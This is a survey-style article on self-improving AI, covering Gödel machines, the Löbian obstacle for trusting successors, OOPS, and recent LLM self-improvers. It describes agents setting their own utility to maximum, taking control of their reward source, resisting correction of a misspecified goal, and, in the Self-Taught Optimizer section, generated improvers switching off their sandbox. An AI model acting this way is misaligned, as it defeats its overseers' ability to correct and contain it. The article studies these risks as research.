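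The Gödel machine's axioms have to rule out many environments or give them low probability. Suppose the axioms specify only that the distribution μ behind the machine's inputs is computable, and a target theorem has to hold for every such μ. One of these distributions describes an environment that stops all rewards after the slightest delay in the machine's outputs. Even a rewrite that doubles the machine's speed may cause such a delay, so the machine could not prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior is one way to assign probabilities to environments, but what the machine proves is then only as reliable as the prior.

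According to the no-free-lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. Some take this to mean that a universal problem solver is impossible. Schmidhuber replies that the theorems apply only to problems drawn independently and uniformly from a finite set. In such a world, the values a searcher has already seen carry no information about the rest. The optimality theorem is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not imply that a better method exists. If the axioms described a world in which all methods were equally good, the machine could not prove that another method was better, and it would keep the one it had.

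### Rewriting the utility function

A Gödel machine may change its utility function. Schmidhuber argues that it cannot install one that promises huge rewards for doing nothing, because it must judge the change by its present utility function.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when this answer is right. In their model, each action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other chooses the policy or utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. Utility is between 0 and 1 per step, and later steps count for less by a factor γ each time. The outcome depends on how the agent evaluates its future:

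- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Its best plan is to install a function that always equals 1, which gives it the maximum value of 1/(1 − γ).
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It sees no difference between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
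- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts what its modified self will do. If its initial policy is optimal, every policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, in all situations that actually arise.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.5 per step on average, a hedonistic agent values playing on at 5 and using the bug at 10. A realistic agent predicts that its modified self would no longer care about its moves and start losing. The change might be worth only 1 by the original utility function, so the agent keeps playing chess.

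The Gödel machine is a realistic agent, since its target theorem uses the present utility function and must account for what the rewritten software will do. The result for realistic agents does not cover the machine directly, because its initial solver may be far from optimal. The requirement to prove each rewrite useful gives it similar protection.

Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he cites Schmidhuber's answer as agreeing with his own. He assumed that an agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains, which corresponds to the > in the target theorem. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption and show that a realistic agent's modifications are harmless even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. That suggests the relaxed target theorem is no more dangerous to the machine's goal than the strict one. Some changes to the utility function are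 also useful, such as replacing its formula with an equivalent that is faster to evaluate.

Even when the utility function is protected, the rewards it counts may not be. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can alter their own inputs through a "delusion box". The box defeats the purpose of three of the four types of agent it considers, including the reward-seeking agent. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as intended. In a second set-up, where the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent acts much like one that only wants to survive.

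The standard Gödel machine seeks reward inputs. If its axioms imply that it could take control of the device that sends them, it may be able to prove that doing so is worthwhile under its existing utility function. Schmidhuber's reply about bogus utility functions therefore does not address this case.

The same protection becomes a drawback if the designer misspecified the utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction. If it is supposed to learn its goal gradually, it will have an incentive to stop learning and keep its current goal. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

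A machine's software can also change without switchprog. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. A Gödel machine's initial solver acts on the world without proving anything first, so it could do either without a target theorem.

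## Whether a proof-based machine can trust its successor

A Gödel machine may replace its proof searcher with a new program that also acts on proofs. It must first prove that the new program will make good decisions, usually without knowing what those decisions will be. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. So if the new program uses the same formal system, the machine cannot rely on the obvious argument that the program will act only on what it has proved, and that what it has proved is true.

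### Löb's theorem

Suppose T is a formal system that covers arithmetic and has proofs a machine can check. T can express statements about its own proofs, such as "T proves φ", where φ is any statement. To trust its own proofs, T would have to prove, for every φ, that

if T proves φ, then φ.

Löb's theorem states that T can prove this conditional only for those φ that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves the conditional for some φ, and let T′ be T with the added axiom that φ is false. T′ proves that T does not prove φ, since the conditional would otherwise make φ true. T′ also proves that it is consistent if T does not prove φ, because any contradiction in T′ would yield a proof of φ in T. T′ therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding the axiom that φ is false to T produces a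 contradiction, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and Löb's theorem reduces to Gödel's. If φ is "2 + 2 = 4", T can prove the conditional, but only because it can prove φ itself. The conditional would be useful for statements that T has not yet proved, such as "the successor's next action will be safe".

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, and called them "tiling agents" because the generations form a repeating pattern, like tiles on a floor. The paper and most of the later work on the problem came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley.

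A robot might operate the sluices of a dam and take an action only if T proves that the action is safe. The robot considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. If the successor's code were short and the water gauge had only three possible readings, the robot could work out the response to each reading and prove it safe. But a useful successor will meet far more situations and find solutions that the robot has not thought of, so the robot needs a general argument. It can see from the successor's code that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe. To conclude that these actions are safe, it must prove in T that if T proves an action safe, then the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this conditional for every action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including opening all the sluices during a storm.

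In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which requires a theory of trust to cover successors whose actions the original agent cannot predict. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask more broadly how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. On this view, Löb's theorem is one difficulty in a problem that would exist even for agents that did not use proofs.

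Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work through the argument for an agent with a fallback policy and a component called the suggester. The fallback policy gives a default action, which could be to do nothing. The suggester may be clever, but nobody has to trust it. It proposes another action, with a proof in T that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. Anyone who believes T's theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

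Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor with the same design. The agent can justify this by proving that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the agent's own, and that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback policy. The first proof may be easy, since the new fallback policy could again be to do nothing. For the second, the agent has to repeat the outside observer's argument inside T, where it lacks the premise that T's theorems are true. If T could prove that premise for all the successor's possible actions, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that each of these actions is at least as good as the successor's fallback policy, which would make that policy the worst of all possible policies.

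The obstacle also affects agents that leave their code unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent's future versions as part of its environment, so the agent has to assess the consequences of keeping its code, as it would for any other choice. An agent that cannot trust a copy of itself cannot rely on its own later decisions either.

### The procrastination paradox

Simply giving agents an axiom that whatever they prove is true does not solve this problem, because the resulting system is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, illustrates what can go wrong.

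Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it does not matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. An agent that trusts its own future reasoning can argue that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it even if the agent waits again. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait now. The same argument applies at every step, so the agent never presses the button.

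An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this argument, because ZFC does not prove that its own theorems are true. The agent therefore presses the button if that is its fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that one can view the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. Removing the obstacle may also remove this protection, so any proposal for doing so has to be tested on cases like the button.

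### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, gives each successor a weaker formal system than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ adds to T₀ the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true (strictly, one axiom for each formula), T₂ adds to T₁ the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the axiom that whatever T₆ proves is true. All these systems are consistent if ZFC is consistent with an added axiom that a certain very large infinite set exists, as set theorists commonly assume.

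But an agent that starts with T₇ can approve only seven generations in this way, so it could put off pressing the button at most seven times. Starting with a higher system only delays the limit, and an agent that started with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once per second would run out of systems in less than twelve days. Each rewrite also removes an axiom that might have been useful for other purposes.

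Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe parametric polymorphism, in which all generations use the same axioms, containing a number κ whose value is unspecified. If a successor proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude the same statement about κ − 1, as long as κ is greater than 0. Suppose the robot at the dam may take an action only if it can prove that there will be no flood in the next κ steps. The robot proves that the next step is safe, and its successor's proof guarantees another κ − 1 safe steps, for a total of κ. Since the axioms hold for every value of κ, the guarantee covers any finite period.

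The drawback is that the robot must also prove its statement for κ = 0, when it may not rely on its successor at all. This is trivial for "no flood in the next 0 steps" but not for "someone will finish the new dam", so the robot could not use this method to justify leaving the dam for its successor to finish. A related technique, model polymorphism, did not produce a working agent. The Future of Life Institute (2019) quotes the computer scientist Ramana Kumar as saying that his team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what building a prototype would require.

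Another construction, which Fallenstein found in 2013, allows an unlimited number of rewrites. It is an infinite sequence of systems, each of which proves that the next one is right about statements that something holds for all numbers, where a program can check each number. An example is "for every t, there is no flood up to time t". If such a statement is false, a finite calculation reveals a counterexample, so a consistent system that covers arithmetic cannot prove the statement. Each system therefore only has to prove that the next one is consistent, and none has to prove its own consistency.

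The restriction excludes the goal of pressing a button at some unspecified time, since no finite amount of waiting can refute the claim that someone will press it later. But Fallenstein and Soares show that the construction can handle expected rewards if later rewards count for less. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and its weight starts at 1 and halves with every step. The rewards after the first ten steps can then add at most 1/512, or about 0.002, to the total. If an agent claims that an action is at least as good as the default, but the action is worth 1.00 and the default 1.01, ten steps are enough to refute the claim. By then the default has reached at least 1.008, while the action cannot exceed 1.002 even with the highest possible later rewards. A program can therefore check the comparison of two infinite sums for each finite period.

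The mathematician Nik Weaver took a different approach in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), adding a predicate for "assertible" to ordinary arithmetic. A sound system of this kind can in effect verify its own soundness, but it proves only that its theorems are assertible. If everything provable is assertible, Löb's theorem still rules out a general step from "assertible" to "true". An agent could therefore use Weaver's result only if its designer let it act on what it has shown to be assertible.

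### Collapsing all meta-levels into one

Schmidhuber anticipated part of this problem. He asks what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, given that the first rewrite may replace the whole proof searcher. He also asks whether a machine that improves its own method of improvement needs a higher level to improve that method, and so on. His answer to both is that all these meta-levels collapse into one, because a proof of a target theorem automatically proves that the rewrite is good for all later rewrites it affects.

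This follows from how the Gödel machine defines utility. The expected reward after a switch is counted until the end of the machine's life, so it includes the effects of all later rewrites. A first rewrite that led to a disastrous second one would have low utility, which would make the target theorem false, so the machine doesn't need a separate theorem about the second rewrite.

But the definition does not make the target theorem easier to prove. If the new software will search for proofs and act on them, the proof has to establish something about the value of those actions. The machine cannot in general infer that the actions will be improvements from the fact that the new software will have proved that they are. The Global Optimality Theorem doesn't help, since it assumes that the axioms are reliable, and the machine cannot derive this assumption from the axioms. Van Emde Boas had made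 a similar observation about Hutter's algorithm, but that algorithm never has to prove anything about itself to run.

Fallenstein and Soares apply their analysis to the Gödel machine, treating it as an agent whose fallback policy is to become another Gödel machine, possibly an exact copy. Such a machine cannot prove that a successor using the same axioms is consistent. It could accept successors with weaker axioms, but they consider this undesirable.

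Fallenstein and Soares also find a problem with how the machine compares an action with continuing its search. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it can prove any target theorem, so continuing the search might lead it to install the best possible policy. Because the machine cannot rule this out, they conclude that it can never prove that an action is strictly better than continuing.

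That conclusion is too strong for Schmidhuber's machine, because the machine loses reward while it searches. In his lever example, if the machine can prove that switching would start the pressing sooner than any later rewrite could, then continuing the search loses some reward. No action earns more than pressing the lever, so nothing the search finds can make up for the loss, whether or not the axioms are consistent. Fallenstein and Soares's model has large, separate time steps and does not count this loss. The machine also needs no proof to keep running its present software, so the Löbian obstacle can prevent a rewrite but cannot stop the machine.

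### Which rewrites need trust

In the lever example, the machine does not need to trust its new software, because that software does not act on proofs. The same is true of many improvements to the problem solver. Suppose a rewrite would make a delivery robot's route planner twice as fast without changing its output. The machine can prove from the code that both versions give the same routes. If it can also show that the proof search will run in the same way with either version, then any later rewrite, good or bad, will come at the same time in both cases. The comparison then depends mainly on how soon the parcels arrive. In a real machine, the proof search may depend on the planner, because proof techniques can read the robot's inputs, and these change if the robot arrives earlier.

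Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that may be easy to justify is speeding up a subroutine of the proof searcher. The machine can again prove that the output stays the same. But the reward comes from finding later rewrites sooner, which helps only if those rewrites are improvements.

The earlier machine with a lifetime of 10^12 steps speeds up such a subroutine halfway through, so that the same work takes 95% of the time. If the axioms are inconsistent, the old searcher might use the inconsistency at step 9·10^11 to justify shutting the robot down. The faster searcher would then shut it down at about step 8.8·10^11. If the robot earns 1 per step, the speed-up reduces its total by about 2·10^10. The machine cannot exclude such cases by proving that its axioms are consistent. It needs some other argument, for example that the time saved also lets the robot work faster, and that this gain outweighs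 any loss the later rewrites could cause.

Replacing the proof searcher with one that tries proofs in a different order is harder to justify. The two searchers may find different rewrites, so proving that both use the same axioms correctly does not show which will lead to more reward. For the same reason, the machine may be unable to justify changing the probabilities of its proof techniques, although this could greatly speed up its search.

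Adding a theorem that the machine has already derived to its axioms does not change what it can prove, but if it adds an axiom that it could not derive, it has to trust a system stronger than its own. A machine with the axioms of set theory can prove that all theorems of Peano arithmetic, a weaker system, are true. It could therefore trust a successor that used only Peano arithmetic, but that successor could not use the same argument to justify returning to set theory.

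A finite lifetime weakens the obstacle in principle. A machine with n steps left can write only proofs of limited length, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from proving that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. The system could check every proof up to that length, though this would take exponential time. Much shorter proofs exist, but Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that for typical systems their length must grow at least as a fixed power of n. The machine would also have to find such a proof early enough to benefit from it.

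To let the machine trust a successor, designers can also give it a chain of systems like T₇ to T₀, or an axiom stating that a particular successor's proofs are reliable. The machine can then make the rewrites they planned for, but an axiom might be false. The machine still cannot establish that proofs from its own full set of axioms are reliable, however much it improves its search.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

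Attaching probabilities to theorems, as Schmidhuber suggests for error-prone hardware, does not by itself avoid the Löbian obstacle. The machine would still derive its statements about probabilities in a formal system, and it could not prove in general that those derivations are reliable. To avoid the obstacle, it would also have to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own reasoning.

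Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in 2013. It can describe its own probabilities correctly if it allows a margin of error, however small. But Fallenstein and Soares report that it faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. An agent that is nearly certain its later self will press the button still has an argument for waiting.

More recent work studies agents that maximise expected utility. According to Demski and colleagues, Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any such agent would trust its successors. They set out to fill this gap. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two agents can be the same machine at different times.

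Maximising expected utility is not sufficient for this kind of trust. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse. The agent would therefore want to modify its later self before the toss to make it pay.

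Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. One version chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its reward depends only on its outward behaviour, because it could achieve the same result by behaving the same way without self-modification. The agent never has to trust a later decision because it has already made all of them, but no powerful agent could plan its entire life this way.

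The other version chooses one action at a time and does have to reason about its later choices, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns a probability below one third to its other choice being green, it presses red, although pressing green both times would earn twice as much as pressing red both times. To prove that this version has no incentive to modify itself, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise. They also assume that each self-modification changes the response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications.

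Their strongest assumption is that the agent, without knowing which action it will choose in the future, estimates that action's value at least as highly as it would if it knew. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. A real agent would seldom have such an estimate before doing the calculation. They call their results mathematical sketches and regard the restrictions on self-modification as severe.

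Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of how a reasoner can assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market. A bookmaker who knew all of mathematics could always make money from a reasoner with limited computing time, so the theory requires only that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

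A logical inductor eventually trusts its later beliefs, in the sense that, conditional on later assigning a statement a probability above 90%, it already considers the statement at least about 90% likely. It also becomes confident that a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic has no contradiction within any given computable length. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the inductor never becomes certain that the system has no contradiction of any length. But these results hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. They also concern beliefs and not actions, so they do not show that an agent should hand control to its successor.

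According to the Future of Life Institute, Kumar thought that logical induction might solve the problem of self-reference. In 2025, Demski and colleagues still found important parts missing. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so they are a poor basis for an updateless agent, which acts on what it would have wanted at the beginning. At any time, the inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a full description of its future beliefs is far too long to be one of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an extension, Bayesian logical induction, that assigns probabilities to these long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this extension and a few further conditions would allow a more realistic proof that an agent can trust its later self, but they do not have one yet.

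## Working systems before the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's group was building self-modifying programs years before anyone had worked out when such a program would be justified in handing control to its successor. The group's working systems of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on Levin's method of dividing run time among candidate programs, or on measured rewards, rather than on proofs that a change was useful. This avoids the Löbian obstacle but gives weaker guarantees than the Gödel machine's.

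### Levin search over small neural networks

Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) used a variant of Levin search to look for short programs that write the weights of a small neural network. One task was to count how many of 100 inputs are switched on, which a single output unit does correctly if every weight is 1. The training set had only three examples, too few to determine 100 weights, so many networks fit the examples but count wrongly on other inputs. But a program that writes 1 everywhere is very short, so the search tries it early. This works because the task has a solution that the search's programming language can express briefly.

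Each of these searches started from scratch, whereas adaptive Levin search, from the same period, learns from earlier tasks. When it finds a solution, it raises the probability of that program and lowers the probabilities of others. Schmidhuber reports that a nonuniversal version solved reinforcement-learning tasks in which an agent sees only part of its surroundings.

The adjustment can also slow the search down. Suppose ten instructions start with a probability of 0.1 each, and after the first task two of them have 0.4 and the other eight have 0.025. If the next task needs a program of five instructions from the second group, that program is 4^5 = 1,024 times less likely than before, and the search for it takes about a thousand times as long. Each search is still bias-optimal relative to the new probabilities, meaning that no program gets more time than its probability warrants. But the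 new probabilities are not guaranteed to be better than the old ones, and the rule for changing them is fixed.

### The success-story algorithm

Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering addressed both problems in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997). Their learner chooses its instructions at random according to a table of probabilities, and some of the instructions change the table, so the learner can modify how it makes later modifications. Many of these changes will be bad and have to be removed. Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, an early-1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, depended on its user to remove bad changes, according to Ren, Chen and colleagues in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The success-story algorithm removes them automatically.

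The algorithm keeps a stack of all modifications that are still in force, with the time of each and the old values needed to undo it. At certain times, called checkpoints, it does the following:

1. It calculates the average reward per step over the learner's whole life, and then the average from each surviving modification until now.
2. It checks that these averages increase from one to the next, so that reward has come faster since the first modification than over the whole life, faster still since the second, and so on.
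3. If they do not, it undoes the most recent modification, removes it from the stack and repeats the check. It stops when the averages increase or the stack is empty.

For example, suppose a learner earns 0.1 per step for 1,000 steps. It then makes modification A and earns 0.2 per step for 1,000 steps, then makes modification B and earns 0.15 per step for another 1,000. At step 3,000, its average is 0.15 over its whole life, 0.175 since A and 0.15 since B. The average since B should be the highest, but it is lower than the average since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because the average since A is higher than the whole-life average.

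The test does not require the learner to return to an earlier situation and try again, so, unlike Levin search, it suits an agent that has only one life. No modification passes the test permanently. Later checkpoints include the rewards received since it passed, so they can detect delayed harm.

However, they may detect it slowly. If the learner in the example earned nothing after step 3,000, A would survive until step 4,500, when the average reward since A would fall to the 0.1 per step earned before it. The test also does not establish that a modification caused the improvement. If the environment began giving more reward just after a useless modification, the algorithm would keep that modification. The test guarantees only that reward has come faster since each surviving change, whereas a Gödel machine's target theorem concerns the future.

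### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), which Schmidhuber developed between 2002 and 2004, gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of problems. It solves a sequence of tasks whose solutions a program can check. When it finds a program that solves the current task, it freezes that program, storing it permanently in unchangeable form. Later programs can call a frozen program or edit a copy of it. Freezing a solution does not lower the probability of any program that was already possible, so OOPS avoids the main danger of adaptive Levin search.

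For each new task, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recently frozen one and the other half on fresh programs. If the aim is a single program for the whole sequence, it must test fresh programs on all tasks so far, but extended programs only on the new task. OOPS runs each program while building it, and adds an instruction only when execution moves past the last one written so far. The frozen program solved the old tasks without execution passing its end, so the added instructions never run on those tasks.

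Suppose a program of probability P solves the current task in k steps. A bias-optimal search would need at most k/P steps, and OOPS needs at most 8k/P. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2. The first comes from dividing the time between extended and fresh programs, the second from doubling the time limit until the search succeeds, and the third from undoing each program's changes to storage before testing the next. OOPS is therefore 8-bias-optimal, ignoring overheads such as measuring time. Schmidhuber expects the total slowdown on ordinary computers, including these overheads, to stay below a factor of about 100.

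The size of k/P still depends on the sequence of tasks. OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and solving a badly chosen sequence can take longer than solving the final task alone. As the store of frozen programs grows, finding the useful parts becomes harder. OOPS also has to be able to undo everything a program does, so its guarantee does not hold on a real robot.

### Thirty disks

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player must move a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,073,741,823 for 30 disks. A program that produces these moves can be very short. It moves the upper n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it, using the same method for the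 smaller stacks.

OOPS started with about 70 instructions, most of which had nothing to do with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. In a week on a personal computer, it did not get beyond three disks. Schmidhuber then started it on an easier series of tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos for each n from 1 to 30. It solved the first five by repeatedly adding instructions to one clumsy program. For n = 6, finding a new program was quicker, and the five-instruction program it found calls itself and works for every n. OOPS solved the whole series in about 0.3 days.

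OOPS then solved the puzzle for one disk in less than a millisecond, but needed more than a day for two disks. After roughly three days it had found a ten-instruction program that solved one, two and three disks. This program worked for any number of disks, so OOPS went on to 30 without having to find another. The whole run took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs. Running the finished program on 30 disks took 33 billion of the run's 679 billion steps.

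The first three instructions of the ten-instruction program raise the probabilities of the instructions in the earlier solution, which in effect changes how OOPS searches for the rest of the program. The remaining seven instructions solve the puzzle and include several of the instructions made more probable, but the program does not call the earlier solution.

The first two instructions seem roundabout because they produce the number 2, the position of the earlier solution in the store, by writing 3 and subtracting 1, although the language has an instruction that writes 2 directly. Before the search, Schmidhuber had raised the probabilities of some instructions by hand, including "write 3" and "subtract 1", which had a probability of 0.145 each. "Write 2" had a probability of only 0.002, so the two-instruction route was about ten times as likely as the direct one.

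The complete program had a probability of 9.3·10^(−11). Without the change made by the first three instructions, the seven instructions that solve the puzzle would have had a probability of 4.5·10^(−14). Schmidhuber estimates that this change made the search about 1,000 times faster and that the search would otherwise have taken several years.

This is good evidence that a universal search can improve itself by reusing a solution, but it is a single case, and Schmidhuber says he needed an example in which earlier experience helps. He also supplied much of the relevant knowledge by giving OOPS instructions for moving a disk and for exchanging the roles of two pegs, as well as the number of disks as an input. He calculates that OOPS could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour with no preparation if the language had contained only the seven instructions that solve it.

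Schmidhuber compares the result with earlier learning systems, which had reached three and five disks, and with AI planners, which tended to fail beyond 15. The planners searched for sequences of moves, which double in length with each added disk. Much of OOPS's advantage over them comes from searching instead for a program, whose length stays the same.

### Building an actual Gödel machine

OOPS can change the probabilities it uses during a search, but not the search procedure itself. A Gödel machine can change any part of itself, which makes it much harder to build. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, 2011) describes an ongoing attempt to build one. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber knew of no earlier full implementation. They had built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) and a programming language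 that lets code inspect and change itself.

Much of the paper revises the 2003 design. The original target theorem omits switchprog, the program that carries out the rewrite, and the original utility function does not specify how the machine represents its lifetime, its rewards or its environment.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber solve these problems with continuations. A continuation is a description of what a running program still has to do, for example "run A, then B, and then C or D depending on the result of B". The utility of a state and a continuation is the expected reward in that state plus the expected utility of the state and continuation that the next instruction leads to. The calculation ends when no instructions are left, so the formula no longer needs the lifetime T. The new target theorem directly compares the continuation that waits until time t and then runs switchprog with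 the one that carries on as before.

A searcher can look for such a theorem in two ways. It can start with a candidate rewrite, choose a time t far enough ahead, and try to settle the comparison on a copy of the machine's state before t arrives. Or it can derive theorems from the axioms, as in the original design, until one has the right form. It can also combine the two, hence the "family" in the title.

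As in the original design, the formula evaluates every rewrite with the machine's present utility function. But it takes the model of the environment from the state under evaluation, because a program updates its model as it learns. As written, the formula seems to allow a rewrite to install a model that predicts high rewards everywhere and then be evaluated using those predictions. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber do not discuss this case.

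They do claim that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is always harmless, because the searcher uses only a fixed share of the time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for that. This is true until the first rewrite. After that, the machine's performance depends on its axioms and its utility function, and they warn that a badly chosen utility function can lead it to a poor program. The comparison also favors the proof searcher, since the original program could have used all of the faster computer's time.

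### What existed and what was missing

*Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* (2012), a book chapter by the same two authors, deals mainly with how a program can inspect and change itself while it runs. By October 2013 Steunebrink considered this part solved. His system, Sleight, translates Scheme programs into code for a virtual machine, which gives each program access to its own code, variables and list of unfinished function calls. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that Sleight divides the work into very small blocks and can interrupt a program between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. A program could cripple itself but not crash the virtual machine.

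Earlier languages of this kind relied on a "reflective tower", in which one interpreter runs another, which runs another, and so on. A program could change the rules of its own interpreter by moving up one level. Steunebrink objected that if the tower has no top, the system's meaning either has no basis or is defined in terms of itself. Sleight uses what he called a "reflective bungalow", with one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, so a program moves up a level by taking a state off the stack.

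The system still lacked proofs. Steunebrink was working on describing, within the system, what each of its instructions does. These descriptions are the hardware axioms of Schmidhuber's design, which a machine needs to prove a target theorem about its own code. It was also unknown whether existing theorem provers could handle code that was running while being reasoned about, included the prover itself, and had limited resources. Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as another possible obstacle.

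The system therefore cannot have produced even a trivial proved rewrite by late 2013, and none appears to have been published since. In their survey, Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, describe the Gödel machine as the theoretical ceiling of research on self-improvement.

### Experience in place of proof

By 2013, Steunebrink doubted that one could write an "ultimate algorithm", start it and wait. He thought people might have to raise AI systems somewhat like children, with regular tests and corrections. As a hedge, he also worked on AERA, a system that Kristinn Thórisson's group in Reykjavik and its partners had designed to grow from a small initial program.

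*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), by Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, takes this second route. They argue that researchers studying self-modification usually assume a candidate change already exists and ask whether the agent can prove it safe, which leaves out where good candidates come from. They propose "experience-based AI", in which a system makes many small additions to its knowledge, tests them against what happens, and drops those that fail. No single change is large enough to need a proof, and the designer mainly chooses what the system should experience and tests what it has understood.

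Such a system does not have to prove that its own reasoning is reliable, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But its tests cover only the situations it has encountered. It can pass a thousand trials and still have a fault that occurs once in ten thousand. A series of small, harmless changes may also add up to a large one that nobody has examined. The 2016 paper sets out an approach but does not prove a counterpart to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem.

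### Language models as a source of changes

Earlier self-improving programs had to search vast numbers of possible instruction sequences or network weights for useful changes. Ren and colleagues argue that foundation models (large pretrained models, such as those that generate text) remove much of the need for this search because they propose plausible changes in ordinary language and code. Ren and colleagues also distinguish the model from its scaffold, which is the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. The three systems below change only the scaffold and leave the model's weights fixed.

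The Self-Taught Optimizer, introduced by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, starts with a short program called an improver. The improver receives another program and a function that scores it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The system then applies the improver to its own code. A new improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of tasks. With GPT-4, the improvers got better over several rounds and rediscovered known search methods such as genetic algorithms, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 they got worse. The improver can change completely, but the scoring functions and the model stay fixed, so Zelikman and colleagues do not regard the system as fully recursive self-improvement. Some of the generated improvers switched off a sandbox that restricted what the code could do.

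Gödel Agent, which Xunjian Yin and colleagues published in 2024, can read and replace its own functions while it runs, including the ones that decide what to change next. The Self-Taught Optimizer, by contrast, writes a new version and leaves the old one intact. Steunebrink had pointed out that a mistake in changing a running program may disable it with no way back. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems in several languages, Gödel Agent reached about 64% with GPT-3.5, against about 53% for an earlier method in which a fixed program designs agents. It does not change the language model or the tests of success. The agent gets its rewrites from the language model and checks the resulting scores but, despite its name, proves nothing about the rewrites.

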